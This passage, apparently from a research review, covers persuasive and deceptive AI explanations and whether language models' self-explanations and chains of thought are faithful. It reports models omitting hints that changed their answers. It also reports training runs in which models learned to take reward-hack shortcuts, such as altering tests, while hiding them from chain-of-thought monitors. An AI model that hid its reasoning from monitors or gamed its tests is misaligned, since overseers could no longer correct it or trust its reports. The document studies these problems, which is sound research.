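| Accuracy | Falls as explanations become more persuasive | No detectable difference (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance on the AI | Rises as explanations become more persuasive | Differed between versions (p = 0.03), but did not rise steadily |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | Worsens as explanations become more persuasive | No sign of a substantial difference |

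People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.03). The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance fell again for extremely persuasive ones. GPT-4o's attempts to persuade therefore did not increase reliance more than its neutral explanations did. The extremely persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off.

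It seems odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in exploratory analyses, which they had not registered in advance and which therefore count as weaker evidence. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. With only two possible answers,

accuracy = a × (share of correct predictions followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

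where a is the AI's accuracy. In an invented example, the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and people follow 85% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 59.5 + 12 = 71.5 cases right. If an explanation raises those shares to 87% and 65%, they get 60.9 + 10.5 = 71.4 right. Reliance has gone up from 77.5% to 80.4% of cases, and accuracy has barely moved. This fits Jin and colleagues' theorem on when a person and a model can do better together than either alone.

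Two other exploratory results count against persuasive explanations. People took longer to decide when the explanations were extremely persuasive, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. A smaller share of people were more accurate than the AI in the two persuasive conditions (23% and 24%) than with neutral explanations (31%) or predictions alone (30%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

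GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect very different results, but they have not repeated the experiment with people.

### Arguments for wrong answers

In that experiment, GPT-4o argued for whatever it had predicted. Other researchers have deliberately asked language models to defend wrong answers.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. The researchers took 500 common-sense questions, picked the second-best answer to each and told language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from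 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84.

The size of the increases in ratings is uncertain. Before the crowdworkers read any explanations, their average ratings ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three models, even though the answers were the same. This spread is wider than the largest effect in the study. The crowdworkers also agreed poorly with each other. The increases are still evidence of persuasion because each is measured against ratings of the same answers before the explanations.

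Ajwani and colleagues used another language model to identify the persuasive techniques. On the common-sense questions, 67% to 79% of the explanations used evidence selected to favour the wrong answer, and 79% to 90% stressed its advantages over the alternatives. Logical fallacies were less common, at 10% to 28%, so a reader who checks each sentence for errors could find little wrong. Many of the explanations also sounded very confident, but the prompt had practically instructed the model to write that way.

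Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer. Many of the wrong answers were unlikely but possible. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, but one could argue that it would bounce if it landed on a trampoline. Such arguments describe a circumstance in which the answer would be true, but add no evidence about what actually happened.

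People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Arguments shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
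| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers by 0.45 to 0.47 points but lowered their ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when somebody argues for the obvious. If a text explains at length why a glass might break, readers may infer that there was some doubt about it. The same arguments raised language models' ratings of both wrong and right answers.

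### Explanations of true and false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked 1,192 participants to rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then received feedback from an AI and could change their rating. The feedback was a label, "true" or "false", and for some participants it also included a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true statement false or a false one true.

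| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

All four effects are statistically significant. Explanations made deception more effective, but the label accounts for about 70% of the combined effect in both columns. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) found something similar when 300 people judged health statements. More than half moved towards the AI's verdict when it gave no reasons, and receiving a verdict often mattered more than the kind of explanation given with it.

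The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title of Danry and colleagues' paper that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and they measured the size of the change regardless of its direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one, so the scale itself may explain part of the difference. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional.

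One of the paper's printed examples also has its labels reversed. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The example is a trivia item, whereas the effects above come from headlines, but it shows that a plausible explanation can mislead researchers too.

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is correct. Suppose a headline falsely reports that a library has closed, and an AI labels it true because the city cut the library's budget. The explanation is invalid because the library could still be open even if its budget was cut. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

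People's characteristics gave them little protection against deception. Those who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Their knowledge was self-reported, so overconfidence could account for this.

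### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, compared trust in explanations of right and wrong answers. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and the answer was wrong in 30 of them. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The study's trust miscalibration gap is:

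trust gap = average trust when the answer is wrong − average trust when it is right

People who can tell right answers from wrong ones should have a clearly negative gap. A gap of zero means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

| Ratings included | Wrong answers | Right answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People relied mainly on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
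| People relied mainly on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which trust was nearly equal. That row covers about 65% of the ratings, but they are not a random sample. Someone who noticed that an answer was wrong would often give their own knowledge as the reason, which excludes that rating from the row. The remaining ratings therefore come disproportionately from people who noticed nothing. In an analysis of all the ratings, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. This difference is small, but it shows that they could detect some errors.

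The differences between subject areas may matter more. People trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business, where most readers can't check the answer for themselves. The most trusted explanations of wrong answers tended to have a neutral tone and cite statistics or research. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse, as exaggerated language did in the experiment on students and incomes.

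Younger people also distinguished less between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for those aged 18 to 24 and about −0.6 or lower for every group over 45. Participants came from both a university and an online work platform, so the age groups may differ in other ways.

Participants rated their trust but did not have to decide anything. An average of 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale, and it does not measure how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

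### Warnings, counterarguments and questions

Warnings are the simplest remedy. Marusich and colleagues review a 2025 experiment in which Bo and colleagues tested several ways to improve how people use a language model's help on logic questions from an American law school admission test. When disclaimers stayed on the screen, people tended to be better at relying on the model only when it was right. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. The model was right half the time, and people with its help were still 4% less accurate than the model alone.

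Marusich and colleagues also cite evidence that people trust a text less when they learn that an AI wrote it. Lower trust does not by itself improve decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If each case has only two possible answers, people lose seven correct decisions and gain three. With such an AI, a warning helps only if most of the extra answers people reject are wrong.

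The experiment on common-sense questions also tested giving people arguments for and against each answer. Without arguments, people rated right answers above wrong ones by 1.76 points on social questions and 1.94 on general ones. With arguments on both sides, the differences shrank to 0.97 and 1.46. This was still better than showing only arguments in favour on general questions, where the difference was then 1.05, but no better on social questions. Wrong answers stayed near their original ratings, but the counterarguments made people doubt right answers, whose ratings fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points.

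However, the participants saw only one answer at a time. Ajwani and colleagues recommend that an AI give reasons for several competing answers, to make up for selective evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that a medical system list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor could then see whether one diagnosis has much better support than the others, which is hard to judge from the arguments for and against a single diagnosis. Neither paper tested its proposal. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues cite it as showing that people can identify a model's errors by reading a debate between two language models, even on questions beyond their expertise.

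Readers might also do better if they have to work out part of the argument. Danry and colleagues cite their own 2023 experiment, in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it gave the reason. They also recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but their main experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the explanations and did not train anyone. Training in logic also would not help readers reject a valid argument with a false premise.

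Fan and colleagues propose software that would check every citation and statistic in an explanation and mark those it can't verify. This would target the feature that made wrong answers most credible in their study, but they have not built or tested the software. It would also miss explanations that mislead by selecting true facts, a technique that Ajwani and colleagues found in most of the explanations they studied.

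### Being wrong about the answer or about the model

An explanation can persuade someone of a false answer without misleading them about the model. Suppose the intensive care system predicts that a patient can leave tomorrow based on their steady heart rate, and its explanation gives that reason. The clinician agrees, but the patient has internal bleeding. The explanation is faithful, and the clinician understands why the system made its prediction but is wrong about the patient.

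In another case, the system correctly predicts a long stay, but only because of a code for the ward that admitted the patient. Its explanation cites an unstable heart rate. The clinician makes the right decision but misunderstands why the model made its prediction. This causes no problems until the hospital changes its codes, when the predictions can fail.

Checking the patient would reveal the problem in the first case, but only testing the model would reveal it in the second, where the prediction was right.

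The experiments on common-sense questions, headlines and exam questions tested only whether explanations affect belief or trust in answers. The researchers chose the answers and had language models write reasons for them. No model had reached those answers itself, so the explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful to a model's reasoning. The results therefore show that fluent text can make wrong answers more credible, but not how often language models misrepresent their own reasons. Ajwani and colleagues make the same distinction, since an explanation can be unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong.

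Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a language model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. This works for a doctor choosing a diagnosis, who can compare each argument with the patient's records. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim applies better to other stakeholders, such as a regulator checking a lender's model for discrimination, who needs the model's actual reasons.

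Researchers can easily check whether a story based on Shapley values matches those values. In *How good is my story?*, one language model writes the story and another extracts its claims for this comparison. A match shows that the story is faithful to the model only if the values are faithful themselves. When a language model explains its own answer, as GPT-4o did in the experiment on students and incomes, there are no such values to check against, so researchers have to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

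## Are language models' explanations of themselves faithful?

A self-explanation implies how the model will behave in other cases, and researchers can test whether the model behaves that way. If the model writes that it refused a loan because of late payments, the same application without late payments should be more likely to succeed, and changing a detail missing from the explanation should affect the decision less.

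### Planting a reason

One common test checks whether a model's explanation mentions an influence that the researcher added to the prompt. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A. The researcher then asks again, adding a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it and not just cite facts about the subject.

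Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they put solved examples before each question and ordered the options so that the right answer in every example was A. Models became more likely to answer A to the new question, and their chains of thought justified that answer without mentioning the pattern. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) concludes from this work that written reasoning does not always cause the answer that follows it. The paper applies the same idea to models' reports about their own state, such as reports of uncertainty. In its experiments, these reports changed when the wording of a situation changed, even though the model's actual state was kept the same.

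*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) discusses why such explanations still look good. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' summary, developers optimise language models to write coherent and helpful responses, which makes the models seem easier to interpret than they are.

### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety researchers hoped it would show what a model was doing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%.

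Many newer models still change their answers in response to hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint and measured how often each model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The average ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Hints based on unethically obtained information and hints that invited the model to agree with the user were the most effective, and rearranging the answer options was the least effective.

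*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It searched both the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint, to see where they disappeared.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

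A developer who read the reasoning would have found a reference to the hint in about 88% of cases, while a user who saw only the final answer would have found one in about a third. The same model can therefore seem fairly open to one stakeholder and secretive to another. Final answers have to leave out most of the reasoning, but it is odd that they so often left out hints that had changed the answer.

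The 88% is much higher than Anthropic's figures, but the two studies tested different sets of models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also relied on a keyword search, which counts any reference to a hint, even if the model writes that it will ignore the hint and then follows it.

Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with the hints. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can alter its output. Suppose a model changes 6% of its answers at random and each question has four options. About 2% of its answers would then move to the hinted option by chance. If the model's influence rate were 20%, a tenth of the answers counted as influenced would have changed by chance, and an explanation that left out the hint would be correct for those answers. Researchers can estimate this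 error by asking each question several times without a hint.

### Predicting what the model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) raises a different objection to hint tests, which is that they work only if models fall for the hints. The paper predicts that better models will do so less and less, leaving few cases to examine. It also quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. The results in *Lie to Me* suggest that some current models still fall for hints often enough to test.

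Their alternative is a simulatability test on ordinary cases. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same set of real records who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. A second language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first decision, and predicts what the first model will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then decides the second case, and the researchers check both predictions against that decision.

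The score, which the researchers call normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.25 = 24%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, zero means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse. The gain is divided by the predictor's original error rate because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points.

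The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The seven datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. Explanations raised this average for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives scores between 11.0% and 36.5%.

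For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. Better explanations could not remove all the rest, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. The researchers estimated the highest score two models could reach, given how much their answers varied. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%.

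Scores also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no detectable difference or made predictions worse. Larger Qwen 3 models consistently scored higher than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened less often with frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4% of cases) and GPT-5.2 (7.7%), than with the smallest open models, such as Qwen 3 0.6B (15.1%) and Gemma 3 1B (12.9%).

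In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight on would kill the four women. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that the car should go straight on again.

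The men died both times, so the victims' gender predicts both decisions and the stated principle does not. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Two decisions can't establish a rule, and a single reversal could come from random variation between runs. But the explanation would have reassured almost any reader, because it relies on a principle that philosophers have defended and doesn't mention gender.

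Although this example suggests hidden social prejudice, the models seem to have had most trouble putting into words how they used complicated but legitimate features. The researchers calculated how much the risk of a highly misleading explanation rose when a particular feature differed between the two cases. When models predicted income, changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Changes in education raised the risk by about 40% according to the paper's text and 60% according to a figure caption, and changes in occupation raised it by 25% to 29%. In the moral dilemmas, features connected with social values raised the risk by only about 10%.

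### Why both sets of results can hold

A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one particular influence, using only cases where that influence changed the answer, while a prediction test measures how useful the explanation is across many ordinary changes. An explanation can correctly describe most of what a model does and still omit the influence a hint test checks for.

In an invented example, a model that decides on loans relies on late payments, income and the applicant's postcode, but its explanations mention only the first two. A predictor has to guess its decisions on 100 similar applications. Late payments or income have changed in 90 of them, and only the postcode has changed in the other 10.

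| Correct predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments or income changed (90) | 65 | 80 |
| Only the postcode changed (10) | 5 | 2 |
| **Total (100)** | **70** | **82** |

The score is 12 / 30 = 40%, higher than any model achieved in the study. Yet every explanation would fail a faithfulness test that checked for the postcode. Both results would be correct, but a bank that wanted to predict the model's decisions would care mostly about the score, while a regulator investigating discrimination would care mostly about the postcode test.

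The situations also differ. Hints often give a model something awkward to mention, such as an answer obtained by unethical means, whereas a model has no obvious incentive to leave out a patient's blood pressure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether explanations that are faithful in harmless situations remain so when a model has a reason to hide something. A hint also lets a model answer without solving the problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports evidence that monitoring the chain of thought remains effective when a task requires several steps of reasoning, presumably because the model then needs to write the steps down.

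Prediction tests that use real cases can also miss a wrong explanation, because features in real data often change together. If two features always did, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, an explanation that named the wrong one would still get a perfect score. Only an artificial case that changed one feature without the other would expose the mistake. The researchers chose real cases instead because invented changes can produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient.

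The predictors were also language models. They read every explanation in full and applied it to the next case, while human users often skip explanations that take effort. The scores measure how much information the explanations contain, but a busy clinician might take in much less of it.

### Training the reasoning to look acceptable

Developers can affect faithfulness through training, sometimes by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks it. Developers therefore penalise shortcuts. If the grader also reads the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by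 taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
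|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in what the model wrote | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the shortcut problem got worse during the run, even though open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Somebody who monitored the run by reading the reasoning might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

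The three figures can be combined. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left about 11 silent. If the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and left about 46 silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Terminology fell much more than that, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A monitor that reads carefully might have caught the mentioned shortcuts, but one that counts suspicious words would have missed many of them.

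This run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and Google analysed it after the fact instead of designing it as an experiment. But in a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence, rather than training in general. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their chains of thought, so the effect might be weaker in other companies' models. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

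Herman predicted a similar result in 2017 for explanations selected for human approval, though here an automatic grader replaced the human raters. The grader could reward only what it had access to, and acceptable reasoning was easier to produce than acceptable behaviour.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an online post that uses "CoT" to mean "chain of thought", collects several of Anthropic's own disclosures. In the largest case, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the grader in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. The post estimates that checking 100 random episodes would probably have revealed it. The arithmetic supports this, because if an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance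 that none of 100 random episodes contains it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 0.02%. The post also suggests a check on the grader that works like a faithfulness test, which is to alter the reasoning, leave everything else the same and see whether the grader's score changes.

It is unclear whether these errors made Claude's reasoning less faithful. One reader argued that the reasoning would not have affected the score, since most of the affected tasks involved using a computer or office software and the grader only had to check whether the model had completed them. Another replied that graders often check for more than completion and would penalise a stated plan to cheat. A third reported that the errors affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, with no significant effect on how often the model completed hidden tasks unnoticed. The two models probably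 differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the errors were harmless.

One of the post's contributors suspects that training a model to give acceptable final answers could also indirectly make its reasoning more guarded, because the model may not clearly separate the two. In that case, hiding the reasoning from the grader would not fully prevent this.

Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks with shortcuts. In runs that included a standard penalty for drifting far from the original model's outputs, the models learned to cheat while writing reasoning about solving the problem properly. The penalty did not target mentions of cheating. A likely explanation is that the original model's reasoning looked like an honest attempt, so imitating it kept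 the penalty low.

Training can also make explanations more faithful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a method that reduced undetected exploitation of shortcuts from 88% to 6% by teaching models to acknowledge in their reasoning when they exploit one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of training and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in later stages. The effect of training on faithfulness seems to depend on what the training rewards.

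### What credit a plausible self-explanation earns

Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and give three reasons to question their faithfulness. A model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers, and they argue that it has no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, which makes it hard to separate the decision from its explanation. Finally, models tend to agree with users, so an explanation may reflect what the user seems to believe.

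Herrewijnen and colleagues are almost as critical of tests that delete words, because a language model may still predict that a review is positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion. They acknowledge that this result can count as evidence against the explanation. They also warn that unnatural text may make a model refuse to answer, or may contain patterns that it can use to pass the test.

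Their first reason is partly testable. If a model has no special information about itself, another model should be able to explain its answers equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the resulting scores for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with other models' explanations |
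|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. A model that writes its reasoning first could just be repeating that reasoning in its explanation, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. The researchers see this as evidence of introspection, but introspection may not be necessary. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so a model that weighs age heavily when deciding may also tend to mention age when explaining, without observing anything about itself.

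The advantage of self-explanations is also small. Explanations from other models, which had no access to the model being explained, scored 88% to 95% as high. They probably described sensible reasons for the answer, which the explained model often shared. In Lu and Ma's experiment, GPT-4 similarly picked out words that mattered to a classifier it had never seen. Any well-informed outsider can therefore provide most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction.

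*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) offers a standard for interpreting results like these. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions, such as why somebody took a risky bet, but its reasoning applies equally to decisions by models. It distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. Accurate predictions are evidence only of the ability to predict, and high plausibility ratings are evidence only of the ability to write rationales. Even together, they don't show that a system can explain a decision, because it could predict a choice correctly and then use a separate component to invent a reason for it.

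Before crediting an explanation, researchers would have to specify what it is supposed to be right about, such as which information the decision-maker used. They would also have to show that a mere narrator could not have done as well, choose a test that suits the claim, and limit their conclusions to the tasks and populations they tested. Wang wants models to receive credit only for the strongest claim the evidence supports.

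The comparison with other models' explanations is a test of this kind, with the other model as the narrator. It supports a strong claim that self-explanations help predict behaviour, and a much more modest one that they contain information an outsider lacks. It does not show that they give all of a model's reasons. A lender whose model scored well could tell a regulator that its explanations help people anticipate its decisions, but could not claim that race played no part just because the explanations never mention it. To support that claim, the lender would have to test whether changing only the applicant's race changes the decision, then repeat the test for features such as postcode that can stand in for race.
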